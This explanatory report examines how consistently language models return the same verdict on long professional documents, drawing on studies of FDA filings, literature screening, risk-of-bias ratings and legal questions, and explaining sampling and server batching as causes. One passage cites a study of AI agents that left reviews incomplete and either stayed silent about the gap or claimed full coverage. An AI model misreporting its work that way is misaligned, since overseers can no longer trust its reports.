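# Do Language Models Give the Same Verdict Twice? Consistency in Long Professional Document Review

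## What does it mean for a model's review verdict to be consistent?

A large language model can read a contract, regulatory filing, medical record or job application and return a decision about it, called a verdict or label. A model is consistent if it gives the same verdict when someone resubmits the same material, either unchanged or with a change that shouldn't matter. A model can be consistent without being correct, and vice versa.

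A case from medical-device regulation illustrates inconsistency. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on blood glucose meters calls for a study with at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the public FDA documents on one such meter and asked whether they showed that the device met this requirement. The model had to choose between Satisfied, Not satisfied and Cannot determine, give a reason, and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent the identical request five times on one day. The model answered Satisfied once, Not satisfied once, and Cannot determine three times.

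Both firm answers quoted real passages from the same document. The Satisfied answer cited precision studies with "ten AG-607 blood glucose meters". The Not satisfied answer cited interference studies that used "5 meters, each tested with two replicates", well short of ten measurements. The requirement refers to "this study", and the two answers are about different studies. Suzuki did not measure which label was right, so the case is evidence only about consistency.

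An item is one thing for the model to judge, here one device paired with one requirement. A run is one complete submission of an item to the model, which has no memory of earlier submissions.

### How a model produces a verdict

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a Claude token at about 3.5 English characters. The context window is the amount of text a model can refer back to while generating more, and it limits how much of a file can go into one request. Suzuki's longest requests were about half a million characters, or about 140,000 tokens at Anthropic's ratio.

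The verdict comes out token by token. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, and that token joins the text on which the next step depends. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, give the conversion as

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

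where z(v) is the score of token v, the sum runs over all tokens u, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Suppose that the scores at the point where the label begins are 2 for Satisfied, 1 for Cannot determine and 0 for Not satisfied. (These numbers are invented, and they treat each label as a single token.) At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent, so roughly one run in three gives something other than the likeliest label without any fault in the system. At 0.5 they are about 87, 12 and 2 percent. At zero the likeliest token always wins.

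Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. Claude Opus 5.5 also rejected that setting when Suzuki tried to use it, so the glucose-meter runs used Anthropic's default.

Many current models also generate reasoning before the answer, which the user may never see. The label then depends on that reasoning as well as on the documents. If the model turns early to the interference studies in one run and to the precision studies in another, it chooses each label after generating different text. That is a plausible explanation for the two opposite answers, though Suzuki did not test it. Without reasoning, the order of the parts of the answer matters more. Suzuki's format puts the label before the comment, so the comment can only justify a label the model has already given. Claude Opus 5.5 reported reasoning on 503 of 700 calls through Anthropic's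 own interface, so it probably answered some calls with reasoning and others without.

Whoever builds the review system also chooses whether to send the model the whole file or to use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step picks out the passages that best match the question and sends only those. The pipeline that Suzuki's employer sells sends six passages, in requests of 7,200 to 8,700 characters, whereas Suzuki's whole-document requests had between 12,000 and 500,000. If the search misses the page that decides the question, "cannot determine" may be the right answer about the six passages but the wrong answer about the file. Anyone who compares two verdicts therefore needs to know whether the model had the same passages both times.

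### Asking again

Someone who doubts a verdict can resubmit the item to the model in several ways, which measure different things and are easy to confuse.

The simplest test of consistency is to repeat a review request without changing anything. Any difference between the verdicts then comes from random token sampling or from the hardware and software that run the model.

Another test keeps the material the same but changes the order of the documents, clauses or questions. If the verdict changes because of where something appears in the input, that is a position effect.

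The remaining test puts the same item and evidence in a longer file. It checks for long-context degradation, a fall in accuracy as the input grows even though the needed evidence is still there.

Reordering and lengthening are hard to interpret without the plain repeat as a baseline, since an item that flips after a reordering might have flipped anyway. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed the contract review study in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* around this problem. They kept the contract and the question fixed, varied which other questions the model could see, how many it had to answer, and in what order, and ran every condition three times. When the other questions became visible, the small model Qwen-3.5-4B changed nine of its 90 answers. Those nine changes fell on six items, and the answers to all six also varied between repeats of the same condition. Without the repeats,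 a reader could easily have attributed all nine changes to the extra questions.

Measurement science has standard names for these properties. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST 1994) defines repeatability as the closeness of agreement between successive measurements of the same thing under the same conditions, and reproducibility as the closeness of agreement when the conditions change. The FDA uses nearly the same definitions in its 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI. Sending a model the same request again under the same conditions tests the repeatability of its verdict. Reordering the material, lengthening the file, or sending the request on another day or to another machine tests reproducibility.

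NIST adds that a statement of reproducibility is valid only if it specifies which conditions changed. Language model research needs this rule because studies use "reproducibility" for the results of different tests. Shyr and colleagues changed the instructions, using five prompts that call for different styles of medical reasoning, while Suzuki changed the day, the order of the documents and the machine. A good score on one of these tests is no evidence about the other.

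"The same conditions" is also a looser idea here than in a laboratory, because the user of a commercial model cannot see the hardware or software behind it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, uses the cautious phrase "nominally identical conditions". Naming the deployment, meaning a model reached through a particular route, such as the maker's own interface or a cloud platform, identifies the conditions more precisely than naming the model alone.

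### Verdict, evidence and wording

Two review runs can agree on one part of the record and differ on another, so their verdicts, cited evidence, and wording are worth comparing separately.

Differences in wording are the most common kind of inconsistency and the least important. Shyr and colleagues give the example of two outputs, "The diagnosis is meningitis" and "Diagnosis is meningitis". No doctor would act differently on the two. Different wording is harmless when the verdict and the evidence agree, and most current models will score very badly on a test that counts every changed character as a failure. When Suzuki repeated 70 requests, Claude Opus 5.5 varied the text of its comment on all of them.

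A change in the cited evidence deserves more attention. On 59 of those 70 requests, the model gave the same label in all five runs of a day, but on 13 of the 59 the runs cited different passages. This can be harmless, since a long file often states the same fact in several places, but it can also mean that one run based its label on a passage that does not support it. Either way, a reader who checks the verdict by looking up the quotation will check a different passage depending on the run. The count of 13 may be an undercount, because Suzuki treated two quotations as the same passage if they overlapped by even one character.

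Whether two answers rest on the same evidence also depends on how finely one compares it. In the glucose-meter case, the two opposite answers cited the same document, so their evidence would have matched if one had compared only file names.

### Consistent is not the same as correct

None of these tests requires knowing the right answer. This makes them easier to run, but it also means they cannot show that a verdict is correct. The FDA notes that a study of repeatability and reproducibility does not measure the reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the condition.

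If an item has exactly one right label and a model gives it two different verdicts, at least one is wrong, but two identical verdicts could both be wrong. NIST divides measurement error into random error, the scatter of single results around the average of endless repeats, and systematic error, the difference between that average and the true value. More repeats give a better estimate of the average but don't reduce the systematic error. For verdicts, the counterpart of systematic error is persistent error, where the model gives the same wrong verdict in every run.

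Zhang and colleagues give an example from a non-disclosure agreement. The model had to say whether the contract supports, contradicts or does not mention the statement "Agreement shall not grant Receiving Party any right to Confidential Information". The contract limits how the recipient may use the information, which is different from granting rights in it, and the human annotation is "not mentioned". Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of answers, returned "contradiction" in all twelve runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each returned "not mentioned" in all twelve.

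The measure that captures what a professional wants is consistent correctness, the share of items judged correctly in every run and every tested condition. Zhang and colleagues put 30 items to each model twelve times, three times under each of four conditions. Their results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, converted into single runs, fill the four possible cells:

| GPT-6 Astra, 30 items, 360 runs | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
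|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in all twelve runs (28 items) | 264 runs on 22 items (consistent correctness) | 72 runs on 6 items (persistent error) |
| Verdict changes between runs (2 items) | 11 runs | 13 runs |

On the two items in the bottom row, a single run is about as likely to give one verdict as the other. But these items account for few of the mistakes, since 72 of the 85 wrong answers are persistent errors. A reviewer who resubmitted every question and trusted the answers that stayed the same would accept all 72.

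Claude Sonnet 5 looks less consistent than Astra in the same test, giving one verdict throughout on 25 items against Astra's 28. But it had only one persistent error, and it was right in 87 percent of runs against Astra's 76. Thirty items are too few to rank models, but the pattern recurred when Zhang and colleagues tested four models on another 93 contracts. Among items where a model gave twelve identical answers, the share that was wrong ranged from 8 percent for Sonnet to 20 percent for Jev, where "wrong" means at odds with the dataset's annotation, which a lawyer might sometimes dispute. Shyr and colleagues likewise found no correlation between diagnostic accuracy and either repeatability or reproducibility, though the models they tested, including ChatGPT-4, are now old.

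### The runs that nobody made

This variation matters in practice because reviewers don't routinely ask the same question many times and compare the answers. A single verdict may exclude a document, clear a filing or reject an applicant. In the glucose-meter case, the record of a single run would contain a label and a genuine quotation, and if that run had returned Satisfied, a comment with the words "This meets the minimum". The record would not include the other four answers, because nobody would have asked for them.

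On many items, repeat runs would give the same verdict. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review incomplete. For each case, it decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, said nothing about it or claimed full coverage, and it repeated the judgment eight times on identical input. The eight verdicts were unanimous in 91.1 percent of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 percent of the time. Other pairings of model and task are less consistent. In a spot check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), OpenAI's Luna graded 82 cases twice and gave the same grade both times on 71.

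The changes also seem to cluster in close cases. The same work ran Jev five times over a set of grading decisions, and every verdict that changed was in a case where the model's average probability of a pass was within 0.1 of 0.5. This is reassuring for clear cases, but less so for people with borderline ones, who are the most likely to contest the result.

Whether 97.7 percent is good enough depends on what the verdict is for. Suzuki considers statistical consistency sufficient for questions about a population, but distinguishes these from a recorded judgment, which is an individual decision. If a model reviewed 10,000 job applications at that rate, about 230 applicants would get a verdict that most repeated runs would have contradicted, even though the total number of rejections might hardly change.

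A human check is of limited help because the expert sees only what one run presented. If they look up the passage cited in the Satisfied answer, they will find the ten meters that the answer reported, and they have no particular reason to check the interference studies.

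## How often does the verdict change when the same file is submitted again?

Current models change their verdict on resubmission anywhere from almost never to about one time in seven, according to Suzuki's October 2026 experiment on fourteen commercial deployments. These figures measure pairwise disagreement, the probability that two runs of the same item give different verdicts. Most studies instead report the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict is not identical in all runs. The flip rate rises with the number of runs because a single differing verdict is enough to count the item. If four runs out of five return Satisfied and one returns Cannot determine, the item counts as a flip, but two runs picked at random from the five disagree only 40 percent of the time.

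### Fourteen commercial deployments

The case of the ten glucose meters is one of 70 requests that Suzuki built from public FDA documents. Each request pairs a device with a sentence of FDA guidance that sets a minimum number of, for example, meters, test strips or measurements. Suzuki sent every request to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five times on one day and five times on the next, through both the maker's own interface and a cloud platform.

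The requests were identical to the byte. They included a temperature of zero and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draws) wherever the provider accepted those settings, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 actually ran at a temperature of zero. Eight deployments rejected the temperature setting, and according to Google's documentation, it has no effect on Gemini models.

The table gives the number of requests, out of 70, on which something changed.

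| Model | Route | Verdict, 5 runs in one day | Cited passages, same 5 runs | Verdict, 10 runs over two days | Pairwise disagreement on the verdict, first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google's own | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Agent Platform | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's own | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google Agent Platform | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.9% |
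| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic's own | 4 | 11 | 4 | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's own | 11 | 23 | 14 | 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 10 | 28 | 14 | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's own | 13 | 42 | 16 | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 14 | 42 | 19 | 10.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | 6 | 11 | 9 | 4.6% |
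| GPT-6 Astra | Microsoft Azure | 10 | 15 | 11 | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's own | 14 | 20 | 22 | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Microsoft Azure | 18 | 25 | 27 | 13.7% |

Within the first day, ten of the fourteen deployments changed their verdict on at least one request. Verdicts changed that day in 101 of the 980 combinations of request and deployment, or about one in ten. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed verdicts only between the two days, on both of its routes, which brings the total to twelve deployments. Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's own interface and Claude Haiku 4.5 through Amazon never changed a verdict.

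Newer models were not more consistent. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed its verdict on 13 or 14 requests, while its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, changed on four or none. But the two ran under different conditions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves. Haiku 4.5 ran at a temperature of zero and generated no reasoning, whereas Haiku 5.5 did not accept that temperature and reasoned on most calls. Suzuki does not present the results as a ranking.

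The zeros in the table are only limited evidence that verdicts are stable. If a request has a 30 percent chance on each run of getting something other than its usual verdict, five runs will still all agree about one time in six. Suzuki calculates that five identical verdicts on a single request rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a chance of change above 45 percent per run. Seventy unchanged requests are stronger evidence, but they are still compatible with up to 4.2 percent of such requests changing verdict within a set of five runs.

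Most of the changes involved the label Cannot determine. In the Anthropic and Google deployments, 53 combinations flipped on the first day, and in 48 of them at least one run returned Cannot determine. The other five, all from Claude Opus 5.5, were reversals between Satisfied and Not satisfied. A change to or from Cannot determine is less dramatic than a reversal, but it still changes whether someone has to look for more evidence.

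The OpenAI figures are harder to read in this way because some of the "changed verdicts" are missing verdicts. On 39 calls over the two days, an OpenAI model reached its output limit before producing a readable answer, and Suzuki counted each of these calls as different from every other run. A reviewer would notice a missing verdict, so it is less dangerous than a plausible answer that another run would contradict.

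In every deployment, the cited passages changed on at least as many requests as the verdict did, and in twelve of the fourteen they changed on more. The extreme case was Claude Haiku 5.5 through Anthropic's interface, which gave the same verdict in all five runs on 57 requests but cited different passages from run to run on 30 of them. Formatting explains little of the variation in quotations. When Suzuki ignored spacing, punctuation and capital letters, the number of requests with differing quotations fell by at most six in any deployment. A test that recorded only verdicts would have missed most of the changes in the material an expert is supposed to check.

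### The same model by another route, or on another day

Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent through Anthropic's interface than through Amazon, although Suzuki used the same version and settings for both. Through Anthropic's interface, the verdict changed on four requests, the cited passages on 11 and the full text on 31. Through Amazon, the verdict did not change on any request, the cited passages changed on one and the full text changed on two.

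The difference in verdicts could easily be due to chance. If the two routes were equally variable, a gap of four to zero would occur about one time in eight. The gap in cited passages would occur about six times in a thousand, and the gap in full text less than once in a million, so the passages and text are good evidence that the routes differ. Suzuki found no difference between routes for the other six models on the first day. The difference may be easiest to see in Haiku 4.5 because it was the only model without random sampling or reasoning to mask it.

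Testing a model on a single day can miss changes in its verdicts. On each of two days, Gemini 3.8 Flash returned the same verdict in all five runs of each of the 70 requests, both through Google's own interface and through the Agent Platform. But the verdict changed from the first day to the second on one request through Google's interface and two through the Agent Platform, although the model's identifier stayed the same. Through the Agent Platform, the text of two outputs from the same day differed at most 7 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for two outputs from different days.

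Something evidently changed overnight, but a customer cannot see what, and Suzuki does not speculate about the cause. In the other twelve deployments, verdicts from different days disagreed about as often as verdicts from the same day.

### How far to trust these figures

Suzuki, the sole author, works for GFLOPS, a Tokyo company that sells a review pipeline designed to return identical output every time. Suzuki is also the inventor on a provisional patent application for the pipeline. Evidence that commercial deployments vary is good for that business. But the experiment is simple, Suzuki plans to put the prompts and responses in a public archive, and a skeptic could repeat the commercial calls for about $1,300 at list prices.

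The 70 requests come from only 49 pairings of device and requirement, because Suzuki sent some pairings both with and without additional documents. The statistical intervals treat all 70 requests as independent, so they are probably too narrow, even though they are already wide. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's pairwise disagreement of 8.1 percent has an interval of 3.9 to 13 percent. Suzuki also tested each deployment for only two days, from one region, on ordinary pay-as-you-go accounts.

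The choice of items probably pushed the rates up. Suzuki kept only pairings where the FDA's summary of the device has a section on the relevant topic, reasoning that reproducibility is hard when a model must find and quote evidence. Files that plainly lack the information might get "Cannot determine" more consistently. But variation on these requests is avoidable, since an open model that Suzuki ran on the company's own pipeline returned identical text for each of the 70 requests in all ten runs.

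### Two passes over 1,131 abstracts

Researchers reviewing the literature on a topic usually start with screening, in which they read titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full. A paper rejected at this stage rarely gets another look, so a verdict that changes between runs can permanently exclude evidence from the review.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) tested language models on screening for a real review of how people read meaning into each other's gaze. The review had 1,131 records to screen. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking labelled each record Include, Unclear, Exclude, or a version of Exclude for papers whose reference lists might still be useful. The researchers treated Include and Unclear as "retained", meaning that the paper would go forward.

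They divided the records into twelve files, eleven of them with 100 records, and opened a separate conversation for each file with the memory feature off. They did this on March 17, 2026, and repeated it the next day with the same prompt, files and record order.

The two passes produced similar totals. The model retained 493 records on the first day and 509 on the second. The first pass retained 261 of the 316 eligible papers that the review eventually found, and the second retained 262.

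The individual decisions were less alike. The model made the same decision in both passes on 1,037 records (91.7 percent) and different decisions on 94. It retained 39 of the 94 only in the first pass and 55 only in the second. Of the 94, 29 were eligible papers, including 14 retained only in the first pass and 15 only in the second.

A team that screened only once would have lost 14 or 15 eligible papers that the other pass kept, depending on which pass it used. Both passes also dropped the same 40 eligible papers, so about a quarter of the misses in either pass came from run-to-run variation.

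The count of 15 may be too low. The first pass was one of four screenings, two by humans and two by models, that determined which papers the lead researcher read in full. The second pass came later and didn't affect that selection, so a paper that only the second pass retained was never read in full and could not count as eligible. One person also made all the eligibility decisions. The researchers call the two passes "nominally identical" because they used the ordinary ChatGPT website and cannot rule out that OpenAI changed something overnight.

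Figalová and colleagues also submitted all 1,131 records in a single file. GPT-5.4 then retained only 391 records and kept 67 percent of the eligible papers, compared with 83 percent with the smaller files. Gemini 3 Thinking kept 66 percent of the eligible papers with the single file, compared with 77 percent with the smaller ones.

When GPT-5.4 repeated the batched run, its verdicts changed on 8.3 percent of records. Between the first batched run and the single-file run, they differed on 17.5 percent, which is more than repetition alone would explain. Gemini 3's verdicts differed on 37.6 percent of records between the two arrangements, but neither run was repeated, so an unknown part of that difference is ordinary variation.

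The researchers do not claim that batch size caused the drop. A longer file also requires a longer answer, and the website may handle large uploads differently. Smaller batches were not always better. GPT-5.4 kept 80 percent of the eligible papers when it worked through the records ten at a time, slightly fewer than with files of about 100.

In any screening study, totals can hide changes in individual verdicts. Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran twelve older models five times each over 518 software-engineering papers, at a temperature of zero. For most models, the standard deviation of accuracy across the five runs was below one percentage point. Individual verdicts may still have changed, because accuracy stays level when new mistakes replace old ones. In the two GPT-5.4 passes, the number of eligible papers kept differed by one, but 29 eligible papers were kept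 in only one of the passes.

### Ratings and scores

In a risk-of-bias assessment, another routine step in a literature review, the reviewer judges how likely it is that flaws in a study's design distorted its result. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 assess 128 papers on the health effects of PFAS, a family of persistent industrial chemicals. Each model rated every paper five times on each of eight kinds of bias, choosing from low, probably low, probably high, high and "not applicable".

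GPT-5-mini gave the same rating in all five runs in 62 percent of cases, and Gemini 3 did so in 59 percent. The rating therefore changed at least once in about 40 percent of cases, the highest rate of any recent study here. The task was also easier than most, because human reviewers had already picked out the relevant passages and the models did not have to search a long file.

Most changes were between neighboring ratings. When Adam and colleagues checked only whether all five runs fell on the same side of the scale, low or high, GPT-5-mini was consistent in 90 percent of cases and Gemini 3 in 95 percent. Few papers in the sample were near the line between the two sides, since the human consensus was "low" for 924 of 1,007 ratings and never "high". A sample with more borderline studies would probably have produced more changes from one side to the other.

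The rates also depended heavily on the question. On conflicts of interest, where the reviewer checks whether a study had support from a company or author with a financial stake, all five runs agreed in 90 percent of cases for GPT-5-mini and 96 percent for Gemini 3. On selection bias, where the reviewer judges whether the study groups represent the populations they came from, the figures were 32 and 42 percent. GPT-5-mini's five runs fell on both sides of the scale for 37 of 127 papers.

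In this study, the most common of GPT-5-mini's five ratings matched the human consensus 64 percent of the time, no better than its first rating alone. At least one of the five matched in 78 percent of cases, so choosing the most common rating sometimes missed a consensus rating that the model had produced.

Results can be much steadier when the text is short and the answer is a single digit. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) asked four models to score 122 patient case summaries written by medical students, using a guide with six parts, each worth one or two points. Each model scored the summaries five times at a temperature of zero and returned only the scores.

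Stadler and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when every run gives the same score and 0 when the runs agree no more often than by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.99 or 1.00 with every version of the prompt. GPT-4o reached 0.59 when its prompt contained only the task and the scoring guide, and 0.94 when three scored examples were added. Mistral 7B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, stayed between 0.32 and 0.52.

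These models date from 2023 to 2025, so the figures don't show how current ones perform. A model can repeat its scores almost perfectly and still often disagree with human experts. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the experts' scores only 59 percent of the time with the basic prompt and 71 percent with the best one. Mistral Large was less consistent than Claude, but its agreement with the experts reached 77 percent.

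### Legal questions

The study with the most repeated runs tested legal tasks. *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) summarizes the experiment, which ran each task 1,000 times with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 under settings chosen to minimize variation. The tasks were multiple-choice questions like those in a bar exam, analysis of new sets of facts, and research that required citing authorities. Two answers counted as consistent if they meant the same thing, even if the wording differed. The table gives the range of consistency across the four models.

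| Type of task | More complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Research | below 26% | 21–75% |

These percentages are not comparable with Suzuki's. The summary gives no formula for them, and two answers count as consistent only if both the outcome and the reasoning match, so the figures overstate how often the conclusion itself changed. The contrast between the rows is more useful, because it shows that the same models that almost never changed a multiple-choice answer were inconsistent most of the time when they had to find and cite authorities.

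*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested only whether a model's conclusion changes. It used 500 US appeals court decisions in which the three judges had split two to one. A model condensed each case to five paragraphs, changing the names and presenting the best arguments for both sides at equal strength. Three models then each decided which party should win, 20 times per question, at a temperature of zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent.

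All three models are now old, and the researchers made the questions as close to a tie as they could, so the percentages are a poor guide to routine legal review today. The description of how the answers differed has dated less. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave the same considerations. On questions that divided a panel of judges, two opposite verdicts can both be defensible. The problem is then arbitrariness rather than error, though the losing party has no less reason to object.

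The three models also changed their verdicts on different questions. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three, about twice as many as expected by chance. One model's unstable questions are therefore a poor guide to another's.

### Why the rates are so far apart

Part of the spread comes from how often the researchers asked. Take an invented item with two possible verdicts, where each run has a 10 percent chance of returning the less likely one. The probability that n runs are not unanimous is

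1 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ

This gives an 18 percent chance of seeing differing verdicts in two runs, 41 percent in five, 65 percent in ten and 88 percent in twenty. The same item is therefore much more likely to be called unstable in a study with twenty runs than in one with two.

In real data, more runs reveal more requests with changed verdicts. GPT-6 Luna's verdict changed through Azure on 18 of Suzuki's requests in five runs and on 27 in ten. Its pairwise disagreement was 13.7 percent on the first day and 11.4 percent on the second, so the model had not become less consistent. In the legal study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 gave almost unanimous answers to many of the questions on which they were inconsistent. Where only one answer in twenty differed, a sample of five from the twenty would have missed it three times out of four.

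Pairwise disagreement removes this distortion, and some apparent differences shrink as a result. It is almost identical for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.4, at 8.1 and 8.3 percent. Opus's flip rate was about twice GPT-5.4's, at 16 percent of requests compared with 8.3 percent of abstracts, but Opus had five runs and GPT-5.4 had two. With only two runs, the flip rate and pairwise disagreement are the same number.

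The number of possible verdicts also matters, because each extra label gives the model another way to change its answer. When Adam and colleagues grouped the verdicts from the same runs into two categories, GPT-5-mini's flip rate fell from 38 to 10 percent and Gemini 3's from 41 to 5 percent. This way of counting is fair if the grouped labels, such as "low" and "probably low", lead to the same treatment in the final review, because changes between them are then harmless. Figalová and colleagues merged Include with Unclear for a similar reason, since both send a paper on to full reading, but Suzuki's three labels are harder to merge.

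Difficulty is the most obvious explanation for why consistency varies, and the evidence supports it. The models were consistent on financial conflicts and multiple-choice law but inconsistent on selection bias and legal research. Difficulty also depends on the model. When rating whether a study had adequate blinding, GPT-5-mini gave the same rating all five times in 87 percent of cases, while Gemini 3 did so in only 43 percent.

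The disagreement rate also depends on which items are included, so a low rate may only mean that most of the file was easy. Figalová and colleagues started with 5,291 records and removed 4,160 whose titles were plainly irrelevant. If they had kept those records and both passes had rejected all of them, the same 94 disagreements would have made up 1.8 percent of the records instead of 8.3 percent, with just as many eligible papers lost.

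The flip rate also depends on how much of the output has to match. On the first day of Suzuki's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5's flip rate was 16 percent when only the verdict had to match, 34 percent when the verdict and its evidence both had to match, and 100 percent when the full text had to match.

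## Why does an identical request produce different answers?

An identical request can get a different verdict because the software picks tokens at random, because the model's arithmetic depends on what else the server is processing, or because someone has changed the system behind the model's name. Long reasoning magnifies the effects of the first two causes, since one different token early on can lead to a different conclusion.

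### Random sampling

Suppose an item has two possible verdicts and the model gives one of them with probability p. Two runs agree if both give that verdict, which has probability p², or if both give the other, which has probability (1 − p)². They disagree the rest of the time, with probability

2p(1 − p)

This comes to about 4 percent when p is 0.98, 18 percent when it is 0.9 and 48 percent when it is 0.6. With more than two labels, the probability of disagreement is one minus the sum of the labels' squared probabilities. For the invented scores in the first section, this probability is 49 percent at a temperature of 1 and 23 percent at 0.5.

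An average over many requests can hide large differences in p. Claude Opus 5.5's pairwise disagreement in Suzuki's experiment was about 8 percent. If every request had the same p, it would have been about 0.96, and ten runs would have produced a changed verdict on about 24 of the 70 requests. The actual number was 14, so the variation was probably concentrated in a minority of requests with p much closer to 0.5.

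The number of items that are close to a toss-up also depends on the model. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Small models typically answered only 50 to 85 percent of the questions consistently, and medium-sized models seemed to do much better.

A fixed seed should make the random draws repeat, but according to Suzuki, providers promise only their "best effort" with seeds, and the Claude deployments did not accept one.

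### The trouble with setting the temperature to zero

The usual advice for getting repeatable answers is to set the temperature to zero, but several current models don't allow it. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that a request with a temperature of 0.2 failed with an error message that the model supports only the default of 1. In Suzuki's experiment, the eight deployments that rejected the setting ran GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

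Google's models accept a temperature setting but ignore it, which makes them easier to misread. *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to delete temperature from their requests. A developer who missed that instruction could record "temperature 0" in an audit file for a model that never ran at that temperature.

Even where setting the temperature to zero works, it removes only the random draw. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the variation that remains. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6 percent of logic puzzles, but on only 67 percent of professional accounting questions and 50 percent of college math questions. The full text of its responses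 was identical in all ten runs on fewer than 5 percent of the accounting questions.

These models are old, and some of the changed answers may come from the rigid program that extracted an answer from each response. All five models ran on other companies' servers, so Atil and colleagues could only speculate about why the answers varied. But in a small side test, they ran one of the models, Llama 3 8B, on their own hardware without the usual techniques for speeding it up, and the variation disappeared. This more lasting result suggested that the variation came from how the servers handled requests.

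### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores most numbers with a fixed number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a compact number format common in language models. The exact answer is 1.0043.

Just above 1, bfloat16 can store only numbers about 0.0078 apart. For example, a computer might add 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in this format. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again.

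The scores for a model's next token depend on many sums, most of them much longer than this one. A popular explanation for why a server would add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next is that a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working in parallel and adds up their results in whatever order they finish.

Horace He argues in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) that this explanation is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time, even though its cores work in parallel. Some GPU programs add results in the order they arrive, but the ones that typically generate a language model's text do not.

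A server collects requests from many customers and processes them together in a batch, whose size varies with demand. When the batch is large, each core can work through a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several of them. One core might add a hundred numbers in a row when the server is busy, while at a quiet time five cores might add twenty each and then combine the five subtotals. The numbers are the same, but they are added in a different order, so the rounding differs.

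On this account, the server as a whole is deterministic, since exactly the same set of requests would always produce the same results. Customers see variation because they control only their own request, and other people's requests determine the batch size. The server lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on the other requests processed with it. Thinking Machines Lab considers this lack the primary reason that nearly all model services give varying answers at a temperature of zero. Servers with other kinds of processor have the same problem.

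*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) also names varying batch size as the largest source of variation. It comes from the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, but it builds directly on He's work, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Near-ties

Rounding differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. If one token has a probability of 95 percent, no plausible rounding error will make another token more likely. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at the point where two answers to the same question diverged. One run gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while the other gave "know" 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent. The temperature was zero, so each run chose its most likely token, which was "know" in the first and "have" in the second.

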